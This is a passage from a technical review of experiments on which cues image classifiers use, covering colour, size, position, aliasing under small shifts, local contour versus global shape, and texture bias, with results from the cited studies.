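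They also varied how strictly the training data tied the two factors together. For example, the digit 2 might always be blue, while 3 and 4 are equally often red and green. A network could learn from the 3s and 4s that colour and shape are separate properties, and apply this to a red 2. The standard architectures they tested did this only to a limited extent, and benefited more from rare exceptions, such as an occasional red 2 in the training data.

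### Scattered points against small symbols

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, ran an experiment that resembles the matched design in several ways. They used three classes of black-and-white images, each 30 by 30 pixels. One cue is the arrangement of 27 points, which are spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in a corner, depending on the class. The other cue is three small symbols at random positions. The first class has one plus sign and two crosses, the second has two plus signs and one cross, and the third has three plus signs.

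Every symbol has nine pixels, so a plus sign and a cross have the same mass. If they are symmetrical, their centroids are also at their centres, and only the arrangement of the pixels distinguishes them. The point patterns, by contrast, differ in low-order moments, because gathering the points in a corner moves the centroid and gathering them in the centre reduces the spread.

The networks were fully connected. The results for one hidden layer of 100 units, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

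| Training images | Test: both cues | Test: symbols only | Test: points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100.0% | 38.7% |
| Points only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% |
| Both cues, 23% of point patterns wrong | 96.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% |

When tested on the symbols alone, the network trained on both cues scored no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three classes. The same architecture learned the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue. Networks with up to ten hidden layers behaved similarly. The score may match chance exactly because symbols at random positions resemble evenly spread points. If the network put every image with only symbols in the first class, it would be right a third of the time.

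The authors attribute the result to how quickly training reaches a solution with each cue. Training took an average of 849 passes through the data with the symbols alone, 95 with the points alone, and 46 with both. Once the classifier had used the points to reduce the training error almost to zero, learning the symbols could reduce it only slightly further.

Wrong point patterns in the training data changed this. When 23% of the patterns were wrong, a network that used only the points could be right about 77% of the time. The network trained on such data scored 87.1% on new images with the same share of wrong patterns, so it must also have used the symbols. Eulig and colleagues likewise found that networks learn from exceptions when the training data include them.

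The point patterns differ in spread as well as centroid, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the centroid. It may also overstate how hard the symbols are for convolutional networks, which don't have to learn a plus sign separately at every position.

### Colour, size and shape in dSprites

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more cues and more architectures. They used dSprites, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images of simple figures on a black background. The images cover every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions. They added four colours, which brought the total to 2,949,120 images.

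The method is based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards without telling them whether colour, shape or number matters. In the version for networks, shape, colour, size and angle each predict the class perfectly during training. For example, the first class might contain only small red squares at one range of angles, and the second only medium-sized green ellipses at another. Each cue has three values, which gives 81 possible combinations, and training uses only three of them.

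The test uses all 81 combinations. The network's score for each cue is the percentage of its labels that would be correct if that cue defined the right answer. A network that always follows one cue scores 100% for that cue and 33.3% for each of the others.

Colour scored almost 100% in all three architectures: a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer. The result was stable across ten runs with different starting weights. Colour dominated slightly less in the convolutional network, whose labels also reflected size, shape and orientation, in that order. With colour removed as a cue, size came first and shape second in all three architectures.

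The result for size is the most relevant here, because doubling a figure's width and height quadruples its mass. Size doesn't correspond exactly to mass, since two shapes of the same nominal size can have different areas. But the experiment suggests that when mass and outline both predict the class, networks tend to rely on mass. It provides no evidence about the centroid, because position varied at random and so didn't predict the class.

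Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Nobody can compute this in general, so the authors used a substitute. They trained versions of ResNet-20 with different widths and looked for the smallest one that could learn a cue with a training error below 1%:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
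| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

They then draw on earlier theoretical work, according to which randomly chosen weights are much more likely to produce a simple rule than a complex one. A rule of complexity K has probability at most about 2^(−aK + b), where the constants a and b don't depend on the rule. Simple rules therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to end at one of them.

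To test this, researchers took networks that relied on a particular cue, changed the weights by a random amount and retrained them on the ambiguous training data. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had relied on another cue gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. This supports the idea that colour rules are especially common.

The evidence is weaker for size and shape. By this measure, shape rules withstood larger changes than size rules, although the networks relied more on size when both cues were available. The authors describe the two rankings as largely the same, but they differ on this pair.

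The parameter counts also depend on the architecture. One dense unit is enough to use location in the stars-and-moons task, but a convolutional network that discards position before its output layer could not use it, however many filters it had. A cue's complexity for one kind of network may therefore be a poor guide to its complexity for another, even though the order of cues in dSprites was similar for all three kinds.

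### Predictivity and availability

In the card-sorting test, every cue was equally reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the easier cue is less reliable. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right class, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

In one experiment, each 224 by 224 pixel image contained a circle and a square at random positions. The colour of each figure was a separate cue to the class. The researchers changed a cue's availability by resizing its figure, then measured how much more a ResNet-18 relied on the circle than the best statistical classifier would.

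When both colours predicted the correct label 90% of the time, the network relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. With the availability ratio fixed at four to one, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's. Hermann and colleagues built on Wolff and Wolff (2022), which found that networks tend to classify by the larger of two objects with conflicting labels.

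These results concern the number of pixels that carry a cue. They don't compare mass with outline, since the outlines only identified which colour belonged to which cue. Shape may play a similar supporting role in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023), where the class depended only on the grey level of a circle surrounded by distracting squares. A small convolutional network scored 91.7%, but only 84.5% when the authors shuffled the pixels. They conclude that the network relied on shape as well as brightness. However, shuffling also breaks up the uniform patches that let a filter average out noise, so shape may not account for the whole difference.

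Size also mattered in more realistic images. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. Accuracy for birds on a misleading background rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

An experiment without images tested the effect by embedding two numbers in a list of 100 input values and multiplying one of them by a larger factor. Linear models showed little bias towards the larger signal, but networks with just one hidden ReLU layer were biased towards it, and deeper networks had a stronger bias.

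They also derived a formula for the direction of the bias in a very wide network with one hidden ReLU layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be the factors that multiply the two cues, and let μ₁ and μ₂ measure how far apart the classes are on each cue before the multiplication. If a₁ is larger than a₂, the network is biased towards cue 1 whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Suppose cue 1 has a factor of 2 and μ₁ = 1, which makes it right 84% of the time. Cue 2 has a factor of 1 and μ₂ = 1.5, which makes it right 93% of the time. Since 2 · 1 is greater than 1 · 1.5, the formula predicts a bias towards cue 1, the less reliable cue. If μ₂ rises to 3, cue 2 is right 99.9% of the time and the predicted bias reverses. The derivation assumes that each class varies very little and replaces the exact formula for the network with a quadratic approximation. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

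Availability may also explain why the fully connected network sorted stars and moons by location instead of pixel count, although a single dense unit can do either. Suppose a star has 900 white pixels and a moon has 600. A unit that counts pixels, with every weight set to +1, gives 900 and 600, a difference of 300. A unit with weights of +1 in the star quarters and −1 in the moon quarters gives 900 and −600. That difference is 1,500, five times as large with weights of the same size.

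## The same object moved across the image

The fully connected network failed on the moved stars and moons because location had predicted the class in training. But networks can also fail on moved objects when location didn't predict the class. For example, if a network has only seen letters at the left edge of the image, location can't help it tell an A from a B, yet it may not recognise either letter on the right. So when moving an object changes the label, the change alone doesn't show whether the network had learned to predict the class from location.

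### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect of the smallest possible move. They took six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and 1,000 random photographs that the networks had not trained on. They then compared each network's label before and after one of four changes:

- **Crop:** cut a random square from the photograph, resize it to fit the network, then repeat with the square shifted diagonally by one pixel.
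- **Black background:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, put it at a random place on a black canvas and move it by one pixel.
- **Filled background:** do the same, but fill the canvas with colours blended from the neighbouring pixels.
- **Size:** leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

In the networks for which the paper lists exact figures, the label changed for 5% to 14% of the crops and for 11% to 29% of the photographs placed on a black background. Every image received the same kind of small change, and nobody searched for a shift that would fool the network.

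A changed label can exaggerate the effect, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar and two of them may be almost tied. The probability of the top class changed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points for crops and 3 to 9 points for images on a black background.

They give two reasons for the changes. The networks discard pixels in a way that makes the result depend on the exact position, and the networks learn to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training images.

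### Aliasing

A layer with a stride of 2 can lose a single bright pixel when the image shifts by one. The effect on a row of fine stripes is even larger:

```
                   Row                 Every second pixel
Original           1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0     1 1 1 1
Shifted by one     0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1     0 0 0 0
```

After sampling, the stripes are identical to a solid white area and the shifted stripes to a solid black one, so even the global average changes from 1 to 0. This effect is called aliasing, in which samples spaced too far apart turn a fine pattern into a coarse one that was not in the image. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem requires at least two samples per repetition of the finest pattern, and here there is only one.

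Deep networks subsample several times, and the factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the total factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, so only one shift in 3,600 (60²) is a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They also trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones.

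The usual remedy, anti-aliasing, blurs the values before sampling them. Azulay and Weiss illustrate both its benefit and its limit with a single white pixel and a blur with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1:

```
                          Original          Shifted by one
Row                       0 0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0 0 0
Blurred                   0 1 4 6 4 1 0     1 4 6 4 1 0 0
Every second value        0 4 4 0           1 6 1 0
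Sum                       8                 8
Subtract 5, then ReLU     0 0 0 0           0 1 0 0
Sum                       0                 1
```

The blur makes both sums 8, but the next bias and ReLU make them differ again. (The paper's table ends with 6 instead of 1, apparently because it cuts off values below 5 without subtracting 5, but the conclusion is the same.) Whether blurring works therefore depends on the network's learned weights and biases.

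This matches the paper's tests of networks with an anti-aliasing method that Zhang published in 2019. On a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the labels from a network without any subsampling did not change, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of a network with subsampling. However, this design requires far too much computation for large images.

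### Typical and unusual photographs

Most image classifiers are trained on random crops, which place the same object at many slightly different positions. This should make them insensitive to small shifts even if their architecture doesn't.

Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to tolerate shifts only in images like those in the training set, and that those images are very uniform. In ImageNet, for example, almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. When they put photographs of different sizes on the canvas, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time for photographs that nearly filled it. For photographs of about 100 pixels, the rate was around 30% in the newer networks.

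They also ranked photographs by how closely the network's internal response to each one resembled its responses to the ten most similar training images. Almost no labels changed for the most typical photographs, but nearly 30% changed for the least typical, even though all of these images were ordinary crops.

Unusual photographs are also harder to classify, and when a network gives two labels similar scores, a small change to the image can switch its answer. One network's confidence did predict how stable the other networks were, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images did. So uncertainty probably explains only part of the pattern.

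### From one place to every place

A shift of one pixel leaves an object practically where it was. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested moves across the whole image. They distinguish two abilities:

- **Trained invariance:** the network sees examples of a class everywhere in the image, and then recognises new examples of that class everywhere.
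- **Online invariance:** the network learns an object at one place and immediately recognises it at all others, as people do.

The experiment on online invariance used objects of 50 by 50 pixels on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. During training, every object was in the middle of the left edge. During testing, the same objects appeared all over the canvas, so any failure had to come from their position. The experiment covered seven networks and five sets of images, including handwritten digits, clothes and computer-rendered objects.

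All the networks scored at least 95% when objects appeared at the position used in training. At other positions, when the networks started from random weights, AlexNet and VGG16 scored close to chance, and only DenseNet-121, in which later layers receive the output of earlier ones directly, did well on most of the datasets. Networks pretrained on ImageNet always did better. On 26 handwritten letters, for example, VGG16 scored about 5% from random weights, barely above the 3.8% expected from guessing, and 84% after pretraining.

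VGG16 can learn to recognise objects at new positions without training on photographs. After it was trained on letters at random positions, and then on digits at the left edge only, it recognised 96.8% of digits at random positions.

But later training can damage the ability. Networks that had trained on rendered objects everywhere, and then on the same objects at the left edge, fell from at least 95% to 79.6% across the canvas. To find out whether the networks had lost their invariance or had never had it, Biscione and Bowers compared internal responses by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They let T be the average similarity between responses to the same object at two places, and U the average for different objects, and calculated

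I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

The score is 1 if moving an object doesn't change the network's response, and 0 if moving it changes the response as much as replacing it. Networks with random weights usually scored below 0.2. After training on objects at all positions, they averaged 0.83 on kinds of images that were not in their training data, so they had acquired online invariance. Their score fell when they then trained on objects at only one position, so they had partly lost this invariance.

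Covering the whole canvas during training was not enough to make VGG16 recognise objects anywhere on it. In another experiment, the researchers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each. VGG16 then recognised each letter only in its own area, and when it later learned digits at the left edge, it did not recognise them in other places.

In another experiment, some letters appeared everywhere during training and the rest only in the top-right quarter. Recognition of the confined letters did not fully transfer to other locations, although it did for digits learned at a single place. This is probably because all the digits shared one place, so location gave no clue to which digit was shown. The confined letters never appeared outside their quarter, so training rewarded the network for ruling them out elsewhere.

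The architecture also matters. VGG16 normally ends in dense layers, but with global average pooling after its convolution layers, it recognised about 98% of moved objects even without pretraining. ResNet-50 already has such pooling but still did poorly when trained from random weights. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which researchers usually attribute to strides.

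### Heat maps for every position

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, studied both small and large moves by cutting 200 objects out of photographs and placing each one at every possible position on a white canvas. An object 75 pixels wide has 150 positions in each direction on a 224-pixel canvas, or 22,500 in total. With a second set of larger objects, this gave 6.5 million images.

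For each position, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's response and its response to the same object at a reference point, such as the centre or a corner. They then drew the similarities as a heat map, with one pixel per position.

In the maps for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, similarity generally fell with distance from the reference point. A fine grid also covered each map, because positions only a few pixels apart gave noticeably different responses. The grid disappeared or became much fainter in anti-aliased versions of the networks, as expected if aliasing caused it.

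Anti-aliasing did not remove the differences between distant positions. For small objects in ResNet-50, it raised the average similarity to the centre position from 0.949 to 0.962 but lowered the similarity to the top-left position from 0.921 to 0.909. Biscione and Bowers likewise found that anti-aliasing improved VGG16 only slightly when the object moved a long way.

Lee and colleagues don't correct these high similarities for the similarity between different objects, which may also be high. Biscione and Bowers's formula would correct a value of 0.92 to 0.84 if different objects had a similarity of 0.5, but to only 0.2 if they had a similarity of 0.9.

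Moving an object sideways changed the response less than moving it up or down. Training on mirrored images was the suspected cause, but AlexNet showed no clear difference when trained briefly with and without mirroring. The cause must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in the photographs or the architecture.

### Newer networks

Vision transformers subsample at the very start. Cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured the effect on two sizes of XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolution layers. They then built versions that filter out fine patterns before each subsampling step. To deal with the problem in the ReLU example, these versions also compute each activation function at a higher resolution and filter the result.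 The table shows percentages for ImageNet photographs shifted by whole pixels, with wrap-around:

| Network | Accuracy, no shift | Same label after a random shift | Accuracy after the worst shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 69.9 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 70.9 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 81.3 |

When a real camera moves, the image loses pixels at one edge and gains new ones at the other, which is harder for a classifier to handle than a wrap-around shift. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested these more realistic shifts on 1,000 photographs in which the object always stayed in view. After a random one-pixel shift, ResNet-50 gave the same label 94.5% of the time, DINOv2 97.6%, and the large version of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, 97.9%. An alias-free convolutional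 network, which can be completely stable under wrap-around shifts, reached 99.1%. Large training sets and alias-free designs have made labels more stable, but not fully stable.

Larger moves still cost accuracy as well. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gap, and pasted each object back in the centre or the top-right corner. The canvas was 224 pixels wide. These are the percentages of correct labels:

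| Network | 56-pixel object, centre | 56-pixel object, corner | 112-pixel object, centre | 112-pixel object, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 65.9 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-50, more augmentation | 49.1 | 38.5 | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 44.8 | 39.4 | 71.3 | 70.5 |

The object's size affected accuracy far more than its position did. Training ResNet-50 with more augmentation (random changes to the training images) raised its accuracy but also widened the gap between objects in the centre and objects in the corner. The background may explain some of this gap, because an object in the corner covers a different part of it.

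The dense layers of older networks account for some of their sensitivity to larger shifts. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, VGG-16's accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points over shifts of up to 50 pixels. Replacing most of its dense layers with global average pooling reduced the drop to 6 points and slightly increased average accuracy.

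*CIVET* (2025) tested shape more directly by asking vision-language models to name the shape of a single object placed in different cells of a grid. Molmo was almost perfect in every cell except the top-right one. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT were more accurate in some positions than in others.

### Sensitivity to position and the rule for the class

None of these measurements shows that a network sorts objects by position. Lee and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to tell from a network's response whether an object was in the left or right half of the canvas. They were right 96% to 99.9% of the time, even when they used only the class scores. (Each classifier dealt with a single object, so it didn't have to separate position from identity.)

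Class scores can depend on an object's position even when the label doesn't. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog the scores 5 + p for "dog" and 2 + p for "cat", where p grows as the dog moves to the right. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the dog's position from either score. But the "dog" score is always 3 higher, so the label stays the same. The probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

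Even if the label changes when an object moves, the network may not be using position to identify the class. When VGG16 was trained on letters at the left edge, every letter had the same position, so the network must have told them apart by the arrangement of their pixels, which means it learned something about their shapes. It still failed on letters elsewhere, probably because the rest of the canvas was always black in training, so the dense-layer weights for those places were never trained to distinguish letters.

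The wrong labels can help identify why a network misclassifies an object that has moved. If the network sorts by location, an object that moves into another class's area should get that class's label, as presumably happened to a star placed in the moons' quarter of the image. Aliasing makes the label change back and forth as the object moves, at intervals set by the network's strides. If the network has learned shapes at only one place, its errors elsewhere need not follow either pattern.

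Accuracy alone often can't separate these explanations. In the experiment with nine areas, VGG16 may have used location to narrow the choice to two letters and shape to decide between them. Or it may have learned the shape of each letter only in the area where that letter appeared. Either way, it would recognise letters only in their own areas. To test which is true, an experimenter could move an A into the area of C and D and count how often the network outputs "C" or "D". A network that used location to narrow the choice would output one of those two letters almost every time.

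## Circles made of corners and squares made of curves

A network may recognise squares anywhere in the image without using how a square's parts are arranged. Every short piece of a square's outline is either straight or a right-angled corner, and every short piece of a circle's outline is curved. A network could therefore classify both figures correctly at any position by adding up the responses of small filters for corners, straight edges and curves.

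Researchers call the direction and curvature of these short pieces local contour, and their arrangement global shape or configuration. The two always agree in ordinary figures, but an experimenter can separate them by building a circle out of small corners or a square out of small arcs.

### Figures with misleading edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, ran this test on networks already trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced AlexNet's 1,000 class scores with two, for "circle" and "square", and continued training on 16,000 white outlines, keeping back a fifth for validation. In one version, they trained only the last layer, so the network had to use features learned from photographs. In the other, they trained all the layers.

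Both versions learned the task, with errors of 1.7% and 1.0% on held-out outlines. VGG-19, with only its last layer retrained, had an error of 2.3%. The figures appeared at many positions and ranged in size from a couple of pixels to almost the whole image, so neither the centroid nor the mass could have separated the classes this well.

The eight new test figures were four circles made of half-squares and four squares made of half-circles, in various sizes. Both versions of AlexNet labelled all four squares as circles, the two large circles as squares, and the two small circles as circles. VGG-19 gave the same eight answers. The labels therefore matched the local contour in six of the eight cases. The authors suspect that the corners of the small circles were too fine for the filters to register. AlexNet still confidently recognised squares with their corners removed, so corners weren't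 the only local cue.

Eight images is a very small sample, and the network could label each one only "circle" or "square". It labeled six of them "circle", so it may be biased toward that label for unfamiliar figures. The large corner circles are the stronger evidence, because AlexNet classified them as squares despite any such bias, with at least 99.4% confidence.

A ResNet-50 showed the tendency much more clearly. Its earlier training had included photographs repainted in the styles of different artists, meant to make shape more useful than texture. After retraining on the outlines, it favoured "circle" for almost every test figure, including rhombuses, but not for squares, rectangles or right triangles. Baker and colleagues see no evidence here that the network used global shape, but a rhombus has straight edges and corners, so calling it a circle doesn't fit a simple local-contour rule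 either.

They also looked for global shape inside AlexNet by correlating its responses to pairs of figures, layer by layer. In the second layer, the response to a circle was most similar to the response to a corner circle, as expected if early layers registered overall form. But when they compared large, centred figures with small ones near the top left, figures of the same size produced the most similar responses, even if they differed in both outline and edges. The circle and corner circle may therefore have produced similar responses because they matched in size or position rather than shape.

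### Training with varied edges

Plain outlines give a network no reason to learn configuration, because local contour already solves the task. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues built circles and squares out of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars, with 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares of each kind. The type of element no longer indicated the class. AlexNet learned this task almost perfectly too, and its answers to the same eight test figures changed:

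| Test figures | Correct after training on plain outlines | Correct after training on varied elements |
|---|---|---|
| Four circles made of corners | 2 | 4 |
| Four squares made of curves | 0 | 2 |

"Correct" here means that the label matches the global shape. VGG-19 improved less, from two figures to four. AlexNet performed almost the same whether all its weights could change or only those of the last layer. This suggests that it had already learned the necessary features from photographs and only had to weight them differently.

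The improvement looks like a switch to global shape, but three more tests of AlexNet suggest otherwise:

- **Random directions.** The authors placed short lines around a circle or a square and turned each line at random. The network labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares. That is an accuracy of 51.5%, about the same as guessing. (The paper gives 59.3%, apparently because it divides by 2,378 images instead of 2,738.)
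- **Fragments.** They took the four figures whose labels had changed to match the global shape and broke them into disconnected pieces. All four kept their labels, with a confidence of at least 96%. The scores before conversion to probabilities showed no reliable drop either.
- **Larger corners.** They drew a new circle with fewer and larger corners. The network called it a square, with a confidence of 84.6%.

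Baker and colleagues conclude that the network had come to rely on coarser filters. A wide filter blurs a row of small corners into a smooth curve, so it responds to a circle made of small corners much as it does to a real one. It can also respond to part of a circle without the rest, which explains the results with fragments, but it can't blur corners that are too large.

The second training set also left a local clue in place. In a circle of N evenly spaced elements, the direction changes by 360/N degrees from one element to the next. This difference ranged from 12 degrees (30 elements) to 60 degrees (6 elements) in the circles, but was either 0 or 90 degrees in the squares. A unit that receives input from only two neighbouring elements could therefore tell the classes apart. Turning the lines at random removed this clue, and accuracy fell to chance.

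The experiment therefore shows that AlexNet didn't use configuration, but not that it couldn't learn to. Baker and colleagues suspect that networks of this type won't learn configuration from any set of classes that local contour can separate. Testing whether AlexNet can learn configuration would require classes that differ only in configuration.

### Scrambled silhouettes

Retraining on circles and squares might also have changed what the networks use. An earlier paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), avoided this problem by testing AlexNet and VGG-19 with only their original training on photographs. The researchers took silhouettes of objects that the networks had recognised and rearranged their parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept much of the local contour. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks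 gave the same labels as before.

Another test did the reverse, keeping the overall form and adding a serrated edge. People had no difficulty with these figures, but the networks could no longer classify them.

The scrambling result is more informative than the serrated-outline result. A network that keeps its label after scrambling can't have needed the original arrangement for that label. Failure on a serrated outline shows that a network needs familiar edges, but it might also need the overall form. The scrambling result applies only to silhouettes that the networks could recognise intact. They recognised only some silhouettes, and no glass figurines or line drawings.

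Earlier results had been more favourable to the networks. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on photographs predicted human judgments of shape on several sets of figures and were very sensitive to small variations in shape. Baker and colleagues object that such tests don't separate local from global shape. A slight bend in an outline also changes the local contour, so a network can detect it without any information about the whole figure.

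The difference between people and networks also appears when researchers describe an outline as a sum of waves that run around it. Slow waves describe the overall form, such as elongation, and fast waves describe fine detail, such as serrations. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) report in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* that people are much more sensitive than networks to the slow waves.

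### Why pieces can be enough

Global average pooling discards a figure's position, and it can also discard the arrangement of the figure's pieces. Suppose that each unit in the last convolution layer receives input from a small patch of the image. If two images contain the same patches in a different order, they get exactly the same average. The network may be very sensitive to the arrangement of edges within a patch, but it has no information about how the patches are arranged. (Real scrambling also changes the patches that lie across a cut, so the score would change a little.)

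BagNet-33, from the experiments on image borders, works in this way. Brendel and Bethge, who created it, reported in 2019 that such networks classify ImageNet photographs nearly as well as standard networks. So small patches of a photograph apparently contain enough information for a network to do well without using their arrangement.

AlexNet and VGG-19 don't have this restriction. Their dense layers combine information from the whole image, so they could in principle learn how distant parts are arranged. If they don't, it must be because of what training rewards or how hard such arrangements are to learn.

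### Relations between parts

Scrambling is a drastic change. A subtler test alters the relations between parts but leaves the parts intact. For example, a container with a handle on its side is a cup, and one with a handle across the top is a bucket. Moving the cup's handle slightly up the side changes a distance, but the handle remains beside the container.

People notice changes in such relations particularly well. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) tested whether this sensitivity arises simply from learning to classify objects. They used precisely controlled deformations to compare people with convolutional networks trained on large sets of objects. The number of changed relations best predicted human behaviour, whereas the networks were equally sensitive to all the deformations.

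Malhotra and colleagues also trained networks in an environment where only the relations indicated the class, but this didn't make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. The researchers suggest that people treat an image as evidence about a physical object and read a changed relation as a change to that object, whereas a network can produce a label without doing this.

Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, trained networks directly on three relations:

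- **Same or different.** Each image contained two closed outlines, and the network had to decide whether they had the same shape. AlexNet was right only 54.4% of the time when just its last layer could change. Even networks that had fully retrained were near chance on new shapes.
- **Inside or outside.** The network had to decide whether a dot was inside a closed figure. Full retraining gave an accuracy of 74%, which fell to about 66% for new kinds of figures. Follow-up tests indicated that the networks weren't using enclosure itself.
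- **More or fewer sides.** The network had to decide whether the polygon with a dot in it had more sides than the other polygon. Full retraining worked for polygons with three to five sides, but accuracy was at chance for six to ten sides.

People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them fully to new figures. The networks had many more examples of the task (20,000 images for the first relation), so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the gap. The last test also shows that a high score after training can mislead, because a network can learn to recognise triangles, squares and pentagons, and which answer goes with each pair, without comparing any numbers.

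### Arrangement up to an intermediate scale

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion. They scrambled the features of images and varied the size of the region that feeds each unit of a network. In their experiments, networks learned how features are arranged, but only up to an intermediate scale.

This need not conflict with the finding that networks are no more sensitive to relations than to other changes. Scrambling tests whether arrangement contributes to a network's accuracy at all, while the controlled deformations test whether one kind of change in arrangement matters more than another.

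A network could pass the first test and fail the second. In a figure with a short horizontal bar attached to a tall vertical one, 5 pixels below its middle, sliding the short bar down by 10 pixels leaves it below the middle, but sliding it up the same distance puts it above. A template that counts overlapping pixels loses the same amount of overlap in both cases, although only the upward move changes the relation between the bars. The template would no longer match if the figure were scrambled, so its output does depend on arrangement. Malhotra, Dujmovic and colleagues compare a convolutional network's representation of shape to a template in *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*.

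The conflict with Baker's experiments is mostly about scale. Each fragment of the broken circles and squares still contained a long stretch of outline. A network might register the arrangement of features within such a stretch but not the arrangement of the stretches themselves. It would count as sensitive to arrangement in a study that scrambles small features, but not in one that moves large fragments. Whether we call its features "local" or "intermediate" depends on the size of the pieces the experimenter moved.

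The tasks also differ. A network can tell circles from squares by a single short piece of outline, so it gains nothing in training from using larger pieces. Many real objects share short pieces of outline with objects of other classes, so a network classifying them benefits from looking at several pieces together.

### Texture bias and its re-examination

The best-known claim about shape in convolutional networks is that those trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested people and networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly chose the shape, while networks mostly chose the texture. Training on repainted photographs, as in the ResNet-50 above, made the networks rely more on shape.

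The texture test in Baker's 2018 paper gave a much less clear result than this one, although the two are often grouped together. VGG-19 was tested on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of another object. Its first choice matched the shape in five cases, the texture in four, and neither in the other 31.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict images were unfair to shape. The texture often included colours and bits of outline from the second object, and it covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the image than the shape class. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues found that a network relied more on a circle's colour as the circle grew. The human results may have been biased towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

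Burgert and colleagues also question whether a test with conflicting cues shows which cue a network depends on. When two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it can classify ordinary photographs well without it. So they removed one type of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into nine or 36 square tiles and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and to remove colour they converted the photograph to grey. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each. The table shows the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

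| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

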